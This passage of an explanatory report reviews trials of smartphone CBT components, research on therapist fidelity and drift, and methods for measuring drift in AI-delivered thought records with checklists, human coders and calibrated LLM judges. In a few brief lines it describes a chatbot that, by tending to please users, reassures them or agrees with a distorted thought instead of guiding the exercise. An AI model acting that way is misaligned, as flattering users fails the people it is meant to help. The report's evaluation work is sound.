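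Perhaps as a result, people did far more of the programme than in most unguided trials. By week 10, 78% had finished the main lessons and 63% had finished everything. By week 30, 84% had finished the main lessons, which is the figure the paper's summary reports. Almost everyone (97%) returned the week 6 questionnaire.

### Why other factorial trials found nothing

An earlier trial of the same app had a very different result. *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students* (Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues, 2022) tested self-monitoring, behavioural activation, cognitive restructuring, assertiveness training and problem solving. Each student had a one-in-two chance of getting each skill, which makes 32 possible combinations. After eight weeks, scores had fallen by about two points across all groups, but no skill made a detectable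 difference to depression. The estimates ranged from a benefit of 0.04 to a disadvantage of 0.06.

A trial in cancer patients had a similar outcome. *Optimizing smartphone psychotherapy for depressive symptoms in patients with cancer* (2024) compares results with and without each of three skills (behavioural activation, assertiveness training and problem solving) in 359 patients. PHQ-9 scores fell by 1.4 points on average, and none of the skills added more than 0.2 points to that drop.

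Both trials gave everyone psychoeducation, a lesson on stress or depression and the ideas behind CBT. The students also received weekly questionnaires and personalised emails. Sakata and colleagues suspect that what everyone received helped so much that the skills could add little. They also give other possible reasons. The students may not have been keen to learn CBT, because they were young and only mildly affected, and many had come through a website for part-time jobs. More than half joined during the pandemic, when there were few chances to practise being assertive or try new activities. Some also had too much to do. 93% completed their first skill, but only 61% of those assigned all five completed the fifth.

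None of this rules out that a single skill works, because the two trials hardly tested one. A student with behavioural activation had two other skills on average, and so did a student without it. Only about 34 of the 1,093 were meant to get no skill at all. Suppose that any one skill lowers the score by a full point and that further skills add nothing. Behavioural activation then makes a difference only to students who have none of the other four, which is one in 16:

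main effect = 1 point × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.06 points

No trial of this size could detect that. With three skills, as in the cancer trial, the main effect would be a quarter of a point, which is also too small to detect with 359 people. Testing for interactions between pairs of skills wouldn't reveal much either, because most students also had a third skill.

Real skills probably don't overlap so completely, but the skills in RESiLIENT came close at week 6. Adding a second skill to behavioural activation changed the average fall in PHQ-9 score by less than a quarter of a point, and in three of the four pairs the fall was slightly smaller than with behavioural activation alone. So the trials had largely consistent results, with a further skill adding little in the short run. They differ mainly in whether enough participants got only one skill and enough got none.

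On a questionnaire about CBT skills, students who were taught cognitive restructuring improved more at it than those who weren't, and the same was true of assertiveness. But their depression didn't improve more. An AI company therefore can't show that its users feel better just by showing that they've become better at questioning their thoughts.

### Seven components in people with depression

The participants in these trials mostly had mild symptoms. *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (Watkins, Newbold and colleagues, 2023) reports IMPROVE-2, a trial of 767 British adults who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9. It tested seven components of therapist-supported digital CBT, including activity scheduling, thought challenging, relaxation and self-compassion. The researchers used a fractional factorial design, testing 32 of the 128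 possible combinations, chosen so that they could still get a fair estimate of each component's main effect.

PHQ-9 scores fell by 7.8 points on average, but no component made a difference immediately after treatment. The interval for the largest estimate rules out an added benefit much above half a point. Six months later, the only component with an effect was absorption training, which aims to bring people into more direct contact with rewarding experiences. Its effect was about half a point and could easily be luck. The researchers tested seven components at two points in time and used 90% intervals, so they could expect one or two of the 14 results to look significant even if no component did anything.

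Watkins and colleagues conclude that the improvement probably came from natural recovery, features that all the components share, such as structure and making plans, and the expectation of getting better. The trial can't show how much each contributed. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, everyone received at least one module and there was no untreated group. A company can therefore learn from the trial that thought challenging added little to the other modules, but not whether thought challenging alone is better than no treatment.

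RESiLIENT answers that question for milder cases, but it doesn't settle whether the technique itself caused the improvement. People in the self-check group had no course to follow, and they may have expected less benefit. Some of the 0.18 effect for cognitive restructuring could come from doing any sensible course for six weeks. The team argue against this, noting that the skills had different effects on sleep, anxiety and depression. But for depression, the strongest and weakest skills were only 0.13 apart at week 6, and their intervals overlap.

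### Which techniques have support of their own

Behavioural activation has the strongest evidence of working outside the full treatment. It ranked first or nearly first in RESiLIENT, it was the most clearly helpful skill in the 2021 meta-analysis, and the dismantling studies also support it. Whole digital programmes built around it did better than waiting lists for adults with depression. In the trial by Schleider and colleagues, a single-session version helped American adolescents a little. It is the only technique here with evidence in a form close to what a chatbot might offer.

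Behaviour therapy for insomnia did about as well in RESiLIENT, and Harrer and colleagues found large effects when people used it for insomnia itself. In this therapy, people keep a daily sleep record and use it to restrict their time in bed, among other things, so it has little in common with tips for a good night's sleep.

Only RESiLIENT supports cognitive restructuring, assertion training and problem solving as single skills, and their advantages over self-check are small. The evidence comes from one app in one country, and mostly from people with mild symptoms. The RESiLIENT team say it is unclear whether the results apply to the same skills in another app or with a human therapist, or to people with major depression. None of these studies supports relaxation as a treatment for depression, and it was the one component with signs of harm. This matters for a company that adds a breathing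 exercise to its thought record because it seems harmless, although nobody has tested a one-minute breathing exercise in a chat.

Many users of a well-being assistant will have hardly any symptoms, like the man with the silent friend. Toyomoto, Tajika and colleagues (2025) separately analysed the 1,425 RESiLIENT participants with PHQ-9 scores of 4 or less in *Smartphone based cognitive behavioural therapy for adults*. After six weeks, each skill taught alone, except problem solving, had reduced their scores more than health information did. By week 26, behavioural activation, assertion training and insomnia therapy still seemed to have some effect, but cognitive restructuring alone did not. The analysis was exploratory. The health information group also didn't receive the emails and weekly questionnaires, so those may account for part of the benefit.

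### Weeks of lessons and a few turns of chat

"Cognitive restructuring alone" in RESiLIENT meant seven chapters over about six weeks. People spent 20 to 60 minutes on the first main chapter and usually 10 to 20 minutes on each of the other four, so the five together took between one hour and a little over two. Participants couldn't open the next chapter until a week had passed and they had completed a worksheet, which left time to try the skill on real events. They used the app for two to ten minutes at a time. The effect of 0.18 is for the whole series, so it doesn't show what a company's ten-minute exercise would do on its own.

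The lessons also contained more than a thought record, and the exercise was somewhat different. People learned how situations, thoughts, feelings, bodily reactions and behaviour are connected, drew mind maps of their own reactions, and used the maps to look for alternative thoughts. The friend who takes a week to answer would fit into such a map, but this method differs from listing evidence for and against "He's had enough of me." Behavioural activation also involved much more than a chatbot suggesting a walk. It had its own worksheets and a game-like "action marathon" to get people to try new activities.

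Researchers have tested shorter doses of therapy, though not always for their effect on symptoms. *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* (Norbury, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised experiments in which brief behavioural and cognitive components changed different mental processes. This makes it more plausible that a short exercise can have a specific effect. But the researchers measured performance on behavioural tests, and a change in performance, like the students' better CBT skills, doesn't necessarily make anyone less depressed.

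In RESiLIENT, everyone assigned to cognitive restructuring got the same prewritten lessons. Even if a company expanded its AI thought record into a six-week course, the trial would support that course only to the extent that the model's lessons taught the same skill.

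## What research on human therapists says about departing from the protocol

Human therapists also depart from the treatments tested in trials, and researchers have studied how those departures relate to patients' results since the 1980s. If patients do just as well when a therapist departs from the protocol, a company has less reason to worry about an AI that skips part of a thought record.

### The parts of fidelity

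Fidelity means delivering a treatment as intended. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, divide it into three parts. Protocol adherence is whether the therapist does what the protocol prescribes, competence is how skilfully she does it, and distinctness is whether the treatment stays recognisably different from other treatments. To assess distinctness, some rating scales also list things the therapist should avoid.

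Suppose a therapist takes the man with the silent friend through a thought record. She asks for evidence for and against "He's had enough of me," as the protocol requires, but she cross-examines him and he gives up after offering one fact. Her adherence is good but her competence is poor. If she then spends half an hour on his childhood, the session becomes less distinctly CBT. Competence depends on adherence, because we can judge how well she asked a question only if she asked it.

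These parts all describe the therapist. *Lessons From the Communication Bridge Trials* outlines a wider scheme, from the Behavior Change Consortium of the US National Institutes of Health, that adds the study's design, the therapists' training, whether the patient understood the skill (receipt) and whether he uses it in daily life (enactment). *Therapist drift redux* (Waller and Turner, 2016) also stresses daily practice, calling CBT a 168-hour-a-week therapy, with one hour of coaching and 167 hours for putting the lessons into practice. Patients who do more homework, and do it better, tend to have better outcomes, according to *The Internet Intervention Patient Adherence Scale for Guided Internet-Delivered Behavioral Interventions*, though the size of the link varies a lot between studies. A company's transcripts show what its AI delivered and some of what the user understood, but hardly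 anything about whether he used the skill afterwards.

### Three reviews of fidelity and outcome

Researchers usually test whether fidelity matters by having trained raters score recorded sessions for fidelity, then checking whether patients improved more when the scores were higher. They express the link as a correlation, r, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in outcomes that is associated with the ratings, so an r of 0.10 corresponds to 1%.

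*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined 36 studies, mostly of adults. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed reliably from zero. Miller (2010), a critic of matching specific treatments to specific disorders, responded to the result on his blog with "Zero!" Webb and colleagues offered a negligible role for fidelity as only one possible explanation, and warned that results varied too much across studies for the averages to mean much. Competence was more strongly related to outcome in studies of depression and in studies that did not account for the therapeutic alliance, the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on goals and tasks.

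*Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered 35 studies of children and young people up to age 21. Adherence to the protocol had a small but statistically significant correlation with outcome. But about half of the studies dealt with behaviour problems, and only seven tested CBT. Collyer and colleagues calculated that severe publication bias, if present, could have reversed the result.

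Power and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of adults in face-to-face therapy, separating those that took account of who the therapist was from those that didn't. This matters because one therapist treats many patients. Suppose an unusually warm therapist also follows the protocol closely. If her 20 patients do well because of her warmth, an analysis that ignores who treated them counts them as 20 pieces of evidence for the protocol.

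| Review | Protocol adherence | Competence | Combined rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Webb and colleagues, mostly adults | 0.02 | 0.07 | – |
| Collyer and colleagues, young people | 0.10\* | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Power and colleagues, studies ignoring the therapist | 0.06 | 0.17\* | 0.15\* |
| Power and colleagues, studies allowing for the therapist | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.23\* |

\* Statistically significant

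An r of 0.17 for competence means that if one therapist scores a standard deviation higher than another, her patients end up about one point better on the PHQ-9 (0.17 × 6). That improvement would be worthwhile, but the estimate comes from the weaker kind of study. In the seven studies that accounted for the therapist, the figure was 0.03, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21, so those studies neither confirm the link nor rule it out. The highest figure, 0.23, also needs caution because it rests on three studies, and researchers disagree about what a combined rating should include, with some leaving out distinctness.

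Competence seems to matter more in CBT than in most other therapies. Power and colleagues cite a 2014 review of seven CBT studies that found a correlation of 0.24 between therapist competence and patient outcomes, rising to 0.38 for depression. They suggest that CBT takes more skill, since guiding someone through cognitive restructuring while staying collaborative and empathic is harder than expressing empathy alone. If they are right, an AI that asks every prescribed question could still do cognitive restructuring badly.

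### Therapists in two Stockholm clinics

Much of this research comes from trials and training courses, but *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) examined ordinary treatment at two public clinics in Stockholm. The study followed 85 patients with depression or an anxiety disorder, who had a median of 18.5 sessions. Patients and therapists rated adherence over the whole course of treatment, and outside experts rated a recording of the fifth session. To measure competence, the researchers had each therapist treat an actor playing a patient with panic attacks.

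About three-quarters of the therapists passed the competence threshold, and the experts rated adherence as moderate. Patients' average PHQ-9 score fell from 14.6 to 8.8, but there was no control group, so it is unknown how much of the drop was due to the therapy. Neither adherence nor competence was meaningfully related to how much patients improved.

The study was too small to settle the question, as Bergvall and colleagues acknowledge. It had 85 patients but only 23 therapists. Even if each patient had had a different therapist, it would have missed a true correlation of 0.17 about two times in three. The role-play may also be a poor guide to how a therapist works with real patients.

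Patients and therapists who described the same course of therapy didn't agree at all about how much CBT it contained (their agreement score was −0.14, where 1 would be perfect). Patients gave high ratings even for summarizing during sessions, which therapists said they did only to a small or moderate degree. A company that asks users whether its assistant "used CBT techniques" should therefore expect generous answers that are weak evidence of what the assistant did.

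### Why a weak correlation can hide a real effect

Trial teams choose their therapists carefully, then train and supervise them, so the therapists work in much the same way. A cause that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in results, even if its effect is strong, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose that every extra 10 percentage points of coverage, the share of the protocol's required steps that the therapist delivers, lowers a patient's PHQ-9 score by one point. Everything else that affects the patient produces a standard deviation of five points. In ordinary clinics coverage varies widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. That adds a spread of 2.5 points to the outcomes, and the correlation is

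r = 2.5 / √(2.5² + 5²) ≈ 0.45

In a trial, training and supervision reduce the standard deviation of coverage to 5 percentage points, which adds a spread of only half a point:

r = 0.5 / √(0.5² + 5²) ≈ 0.10

The steps are equally effective in both settings. A therapist who covered 40% of them instead of 90% would leave her patients five points worse off. The trial included no such therapist, and its correlation does not show this loss.

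Collyer and colleagues found that many studies reported moderate to high adherence, which fits the range restriction explanation. Power and colleagues expect stronger correlations in routine care for the same reason. But therapists don't always become uniform in trials. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* that adherence and competence can vary significantly among therapists even after intensive training. Range restriction is a good reason not to treat the weak correlations as proof that fidelity is unimportant, but it doesn't prove that fidelity matters.

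Errors in the ratings weaken correlations too. Suppose the true correlation between adherence and outcome is 0.20, the adherence rating has a reliability of 0.5 and the outcome questionnaire has one of 0.8. Researchers can then expect to see a correlation of 0.20 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.13. A reliability of 0.5 is plausible when raters hear only a few sessions. In the studies that Power and colleagues reviewed, raters heard about a third of the sessions on average.

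Therapists also adapt to the patient. If a patient's father has just died, a good therapist may put the thought record aside and listen, and the patient may do as well as anyone else. If therapists mostly depart from the protocol at moments like this, studies can find no link between adherence and outcome even though skipping steps at random would do harm. *The implementation and adherence to evidence-based protocols for psychotherapy for depression* reports that modifying the protocol was common among the Dutch therapists in its focus groups, partly because of patients' characteristics.

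One of these therapists described starting with CBT when a patient also had personality problems and changing course if it didn't work. This habit distorts the data in the opposite direction, because patients who improve early stay on the protocol while the therapist tries other things with the rest. Adherence then correlates with good outcomes even if it doesn't contribute to them. The small positive correlations in the reviews could therefore be too high or too low.

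A correlation also measures only a straight-line relationship, and the true one may be curved. Collyer and colleagues mention a review suggesting that delivering more than around 60–80% of a programme may not improve results. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study of CBT that found no steady link between competence and outcome, although the top 10% of therapists had the best results and the bottom 10% the worst. In a study of drug counselling that Power and colleagues cite, medium adherence worked better than low or high adherence. Bergvall and colleagues looked for a curved relationship in Stockholm and found none.

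*Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a German trial in which trainee therapists treated depressed patients with 20 sessions of CBT, and only some of the trainees received feedback on their competence. The feedback made the trainees more competent, but their patients' depression didn't improve more. Because this was an experiment, it is stronger evidence that extra competence adds little than a correlation would be. But all the trainees worked from the same protocol under supervision, so the trial compared adequate delivery with better delivery and can't show what happens when a therapist leaves out the main technique.

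### Technique, or what all therapies share

The psychologist Bruce Wampold and others argue that therapies work mainly through common factors, which nearly all therapies share. These include a good alliance, empathy, and a convincing explanation that leads patients to expect improvement. This would explain the weak correlations, because a therapist who abandons the CBT protocol usually still provides all of these. Boswell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that supports the argument. It found no significant difference in outcome between treatments that followed a manual and treatments that didn't.

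Defenders of specific techniques reply that the common factors don't explain much either. Power and colleagues report that the alliance accounts for 7.7% of the variation in outcomes, empathy for 7.8%, and how credible the patient finds the treatment for 1.4%, compared with 5.3% for the combined fidelity rating (the square of its 0.23 correlation with outcome). The comparison is shaky, because the interval around 0.23 allows anything from almost nothing to 18%. But it shows that small correlations are normal in this field, so a small one for fidelity isn't particular evidence against specific techniques.

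Waller and Turner also question whether a good alliance relieves symptoms or the reverse. Several studies that followed patients over time found that early symptom relief improved the alliance, so a good relationship may be partly a result of effective therapy. Wade and Waller (2025), in *Ten generic competences to improve outcomes of cognitive behaviour therapy*, draw on two later meta-analyses and conclude that the alliance and symptom relief strengthen each other. Waller and Turner further argue that manuals lead to better outcomes and lower costs than unstructured therapy, especially with less experienced therapists, which is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis that Boswell and colleagues cite. The underlying claim that all psychotherapies are equally effective is still controversial, according to Sanders (2026) in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*.

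The two sides may be separating things that work together. Power and colleagues note that explaining why a technique should help is a technical skill that also makes the treatment more credible. Likewise, an anxious patient is more likely to face what he fears if he trusts the therapist who suggests it.

A company with an AI thought record can't use the common-factors argument to excuse departures from the protocol and also advertise that its product "uses CBT techniques." If technique matters little, skipping the evidence columns does little harm, but using CBT techniques is also little reason to expect benefit. The company would instead need evidence that its assistant supplies the common factors, for instance that users come to trust it and that this trust helps them. If technique does matter, using CBT techniques is a reason to expect benefit, but only when the model actually delivers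 them.

Unguided programmes produce a small benefit without any therapist, so a relationship with a person can't be necessary for all of it. But these programmes still offer structure, an explanation and hope, so they don't settle the dispute.

### How therapists drift

Waller and Turner define therapist drift, the subject of Waller's *Evidence-based treatment and therapist drift* (2009), as failing to deliver a treatment adequately despite having the training and resources. Therapists who drift tend to talk more and ask less of the patient, leaving out the active work that is supposed to change behaviour. Bergvall and colleagues cite a survey of 317 CBT therapists in which 11% said they often used protocols and 30% said they never did. They also cite a trial of CBT for panic disorder in which adherence declined over the sessions, even though researchers were monitoring it.

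Waller and Turner think that therapists' own anxiety is a major cause of departures from the protocol. They use the psychologist Paul Meehl's phrase "spun-glass theory of the mind" for the belief that patients will break if asked to do anything difficult. In one experiment they describe, clinicians who had learned more about the possible harms of exposure to feared situations gave patients easier tasks and calmed them when they should not have. Therapists may not notice that they are departing from the protocol, since the great majority rate their own skill as well above average.

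A language model can also depart from the protocol, though not out of anxiety. If it tends to please users, as RAND's researchers suspect chatbots do, it may reassure the man about his friend instead of having him test the thought.

How much harm therapists do by drifting from the protocol is less certain than Waller and Turner suggest. They argue that trial results carry over to ordinary clinics when therapists deliver the treatment properly, but not when they deliver it differently. However, clinics that deliver a treatment differently may also have longer waiting lists, less supervision or more severely ill patients, any of which could worsen their results.

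### Flexibility within fidelity

Few defenders of protocols want therapists to read from a script. The psychologist Philip Kendall recommends "flexibility within fidelity". Under this approach, as *Integrating cognitive behavioral therapy into music therapy methods* explains, therapists identify the core components that produce change, keep them, and adapt the rest to the patient's needs, preferences and culture. For example, a therapist might turn a homework task into an activity during the session. British guidance on complex treatments similarly allows the form of a treatment to vary while its underlying functions stay the same, according to *Adaptation, personalization and capacity in mental health treatments*.

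In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, Wiltsey Stirman, Gutner and colleagues likewise distinguish changes that preserve fidelity to the treatment from changes that don't. In a thought record, asking for the evidence against the thought before the evidence for it probably preserves the exercise, as does replacing "automatic thought" with "what went through your mind". Writing the evidence on the user's behalf does not preserve the exercise.

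Some evidence supports flexibility. *Treatment adherence: the importance of therapist flexibility in relation to therapy outcomes*, a study of psychodynamic therapy, found that variation in a therapist's adherence between sessions with the same patient accounted for about 10% of the differences in outcome. More variation was associated with better outcomes. Boswell and colleagues add that rigid adherence can do harm, and they want therapists to learn how to respond to particular signs of trouble, such as a patient who withdraws or stops believing that the treatment can help.

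Wade and Waller recommend adapting a protocol competently rather than following it rigidly or rejecting it. They rely partly on a review by Power and colleagues, which found that outcome correlated significantly with competence but not with adherence. Wade and Waller overstate this finding when they say that competence predicts outcome significantly better than adherence does. The intervals for the two correlations (0.07 to 0.26 for competence and −0.03 to 0.16 for adherence) overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Their advice is still sensible, but better evidence for it comes from trials in which personalised treatment did slightly better than standard treatment.

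Flexibility within fidelity has a weakness, which is that someone has to know which components are core. For cognitive restructuring, nobody has shown that the evidence columns are essential, and the lessons in RESiLIENT used mind maps instead. Collyer and colleagues mention a study of group counselling for young people in which one prescribed component, challenging the client, was associated with more aggression and worse school results. Deciding what is core to a thought record is therefore a reasonable judgement based on CBT theory, and a company that adapts the exercise should say what it has treated as core and why.

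### What carries over to an AI

Nearly all of this research is about trained people treating patients in person. Power and colleagues excluded treatment by internet or telephone, so their figures include no therapy delivered by text, let alone by AI. Some lessons still apply to AI. Among human therapists, a higher adherence score is a poor guide to whether patients improve, so a company shouldn't present its AI's high score as evidence of benefit. Small departures, such as omitting a summary, are also unlikely to make the therapy much less helpful to users.

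Studies of human therapists include few large departures from the protocol. Even a therapist rated poorly for cognitive restructuring has usually done some of it. An AI may skip it and give the user a balanced thought in its first reply, or agree that his friend has probably had enough of him. Because the studies cover too narrow a range of departures (range restriction), their correlations are useless for estimating how much benefit is lost in such a session.

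The case for flexibility doesn't easily carry over to AI either. It depends on the therapist departing from the protocol because of something she noticed about the patient, and on her being able to see next week whether that helped. A model may skip a step because the conversation has become long or the user changed the subject. Studies of skilled human flexibility don't support a model's departures unless the company can show that they happen when users need them.

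Using one AI model for many patients also changes the risk, because a single fault can affect all of them. Suppose 1,000 therapists have 20 patients each. If 5% of the therapists never ask for evidence against a thought, 1,000 of the 20,000 patients miss that step. If one model serves all 20,000 and an update causes it to stop asking, they can all miss the step from the same day. The company can also fix the fault for everyone at once, if it notices.

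Departures from a protocol are easier to test in software than with human therapists. Researchers can hardly ask therapists to deliver half a treatment badly, but a company could randomly assign willing users with everyday worries to two versions of its thought record, one that always includes the evidence step and one that skips to the balanced thought. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in how users feel a week later, the company would need answers from about 1,600 people per version, a modest number for a popular app. The result would be better evidence of how much its AI's departures reduce the benefit to users than any correlation from human therapists.

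## Measuring drift in AI-delivered exercises, step by step

A company needs to know how often its AI departs from the protocol before it can test whether those departures matter. Using a method from research on human therapists, people can list what the AI must and must not do and check a sample of sessions against the list. An LLM judge, a language model that scores transcripts, can then check the rest. Reading a few transcripts without such a list isn't enough, because a conversation can run smoothly and still leave out half the exercise.

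In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on ARC, a voice assistant for older adults. Over three days, 80 people aged 65 to 80 had up to six sessions with ARC on a tablet, averaging six minutes each. In two sessions, ARC asked about mood or about memory and thinking. In the other four, it led them in practising memory strategies, talking about the past, or planning small changes in their physical or social life. The planning sessions drew on behavioural activation and on motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that helps people voice their own reasons for changing. The study didn't measure whether anyone's health improved. ARC ran on a December 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but the method works for any model.

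### List the required and forbidden acts

The protocol has to become a list of acts that someone can find in a transcript, because coders can usually agree on whether an AI asked for a fact that counts against the thought, even when they may argue over whether it "delivered a thought record". The required acts for the ten-minute thought record might look like this.

| Step | Counts as delivered | Does not count |
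| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation | Asks what happened | Goes straight to advice |
| Feeling | Asks for the feeling and a rating out of 100 | Names the feeling for the user |
| Automatic thought | Asks what went through the user's mind | Guesses the thought without checking |
| Evidence for | Asks for facts that support the thought | Tells the user that there are none |
| Evidence against | Asks for facts against it before offering any | Lists them and asks the user to agree |
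| Balanced thought | Asks the user to write one from both lists | Supplies one |
| Second rating | Asks for the same rating again | Asks whether the user feels better |

The company also needs a list of forbidden acts, because an AI could complete all seven steps and still do harm. The list might include agreeing with the user that the friend has had enough of them, offering a diagnosis, and continuing the exercise after the user mentions suicide.

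Checklists like this already exist for human clinicians. The one in *Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use* has boxes for "yes", "no" and "not applicable" beside each step, and the score measures how fully the clinician covered the applicable steps. In an app, the "not applicable" box matters when a user leaves early, for example after naming the thought. The AI hasn't skipped the last four steps, so the company should count the session as unfinished rather than poorly delivered.

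Viranda and colleagues also sorted ARC's departures into types. Content drift is material that doesn't belong in the session. Functional drift is an action the session doesn't allow, such as giving coping advice during a check-in. Process drift covers mistakes like asking several unrelated questions at once or ending too early. Boundary violations and "misgrounded" responses had separate labels, and one turn could have several.

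### Three rating scales and when to use them

A company can also use a published scale, if the scale fits the session.

| Scale | Scoring | Usual pass mark | Use it for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale | 11 items, each 0 to 6 | 40 out of 66 | A full session of CBT |
| Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale, short form | 14 items, each 0 to 6 | An average of 3 | A full session of behavioural activation |
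| Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity scale (MITI) | Four ratings from 1 to 5, plus counts of behaviours | For "good": average ratings of 4 and two reflections per question, among others | A conversation about changing one specific behaviour |

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale covers general skills, such as collaborating with the patient, and CBT skills, such as focusing on key thoughts. *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (Young and Beck, 1980) warns that the scale's most serious problem is a "halo effect", in which raters who think a therapist is good score everything high. Raters could easily overrate a fluent, friendly AI in the same way.

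The scale also isn't designed to show which step is missing. In the revised version (Blackburn, James and colleagues, 2001, *Cognitive Therapy Scale*), a therapist scores 0 if she didn't do what the item requires and 6 if she did it with great skill, so each score mixes protocol adherence with competence. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* describes separate ratings of adherence and competence, both with good agreement between raters. A Beck Institute rubric (Miller, 2022, *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised*) puts yes/no questions under each item, which makes it a better model for a list of required acts.

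Some items, such as reviewing homework, make little sense for a single ten-minute exercise. *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* merges twelve items into four and tests them on 15-minute samples, so the four-item scale may suit short exercises better. But it still gives only a broad impression of quality, and a company would need its own checklist to find a skipped step.

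The Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale is closer to a checklist. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) adapts items from this scale and another checklist to evaluate a chatbot. Therapists rated, for instance, whether the chatbot assessed mood, helped schedule meaningful activities and dealt with obstacles. The scale suits a whole planning conversation, but not a chat in which the AI only suggests a walk.

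Coders using the MITI rate a session overall and count what the clinician says, including two things clinicians should avoid, persuading and confronting. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) limits the tool to conversations aimed at changing a specific behaviour, such as drinking less, so it doesn't suit a thought record, which aims to change a thought. The manual recommends coding random 20-minute segments, and using only the counts for sessions of two to five minutes. The counts may also be more dependable than the overall ratings. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* dropped the ratings because coders disagreed too much about them, and kept the counts.

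### Choose real and simulated sessions

Real sessions show what users get. In simulated sessions, an actor or another language model plays the user, so a company can test every version of its AI on the same situations, including rare and dangerous ones. Bergvall and colleagues similarly used an actor in their Stockholm study because a therapist's competence varies from patient to patient. However, a simulated user may be more patient than a real one. The therapists who rated the behavioural activation chatbot also rated how authentic its simulated users were, which is a sensible check.

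For real sessions, someone outside the product team should draw the sample at random, because a team that picks its own transcripts may choose the ones it likes, even without meaning to. In the trial behind *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics*, an independent member of the trials unit drew 251 of 2,269 sessions, and an outside expert re-rated 30 of them.

The sample should include sessions that users abandoned. Viranda and colleagues kept only sessions with at least eight turns, from people who completed all three days. Of the 98 people who enrolled, 80 remained. If ARC performed worse with those who left, its published coverage is too high.

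### Have people code sessions and measure their agreement

At least two people should independently code the same sessions without knowing which version of the AI was used. In *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, the outside coders didn't know which training a clinician had received or whether the recording was made before or after it. For ARC, three people coded 60 sessions, ten of each type, and used their disagreements to clarify the definitions. The study's first author then decided the final labels.

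Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is when drift is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 turns as drift, but only five of their choices match. They also agree that 85 turns are fine, so they agree on 90% of turns. But two people who each marked 10 turns at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders improve on chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

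κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers often call values above about 0.6 substantial.

Kappa suits yes/no labels. For scores such as a session's coverage, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions rather than disagreement between raters. Suppose a person scores three sessions at 60%, 70% and 80%, and an LLM judge scores them at 70%, 80% and 90%. The judge ranks the sessions in the same order as the person but scores each one ten points higher. An ICC for absolute agreement counts that gap as disagreement and comes to 0.67, while an ordinary correlation ignores it and comes to 1. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) recommends reporting whether an LLM judge ranks responses as people do,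 whether its scores match theirs, and how lenient it is.

Even experts agree only moderately when rating CBT sessions. Training consultants in the study by Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues rated the same 15 sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale with an ICC of 0.61, though they agreed on who passed in 93% of cases. In the German trial of trainees (*Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*), the ICC ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, depending on the session.

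Coders can agree much less when they judge which response is better than when they record what happened. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts chose between CBT responses without knowing how each was produced, and their agreement was close to chance, with a highest kappa of 0.12. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026), two supervisors reached a kappa of 0.71 on 60 yes/no items about therapy sessions. But when clinicians compared two pieces of written feedback, their kappa was 0.15 for which was more actionable and about zero for which was clearer. A company will get more reliable data by asking coders whether the AI asked for evidence than by asking whether it responded well.

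### Calibrate an LLM judge

Human coding is slow, and according to *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing*, coders generally need more than 40 hours of training to use an earlier version of the MITI. An LLM judge can score thousands of transcripts, but the company must first compare the judge's scores with those of human coders on sessions that the company didn't use to develop the judge's instructions.

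Viranda and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, giving it their coding manual, the session's protocol and four coded sessions of the same type as examples. They tested it on the other 36 of their 60 sessions. On these, the judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.70 across all labels, but the ICC for the drift rate was only 0.22. An overall kappa can be high even when the drift rate is measured poorly, because most turns follow the protocol and are easy to label.

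As a further check, a co-author who hadn't helped create the reference labels coded 12 new sessions, and the first author helped settle the final human labels. Neither could see the judge's labels. On these sessions, the judge did well on coverage of the techniques taken from therapy, with an ICC of 0.74. But this estimate is very uncertain because there were only 12 sessions, and the interval ran from 0.34 to 0.91.

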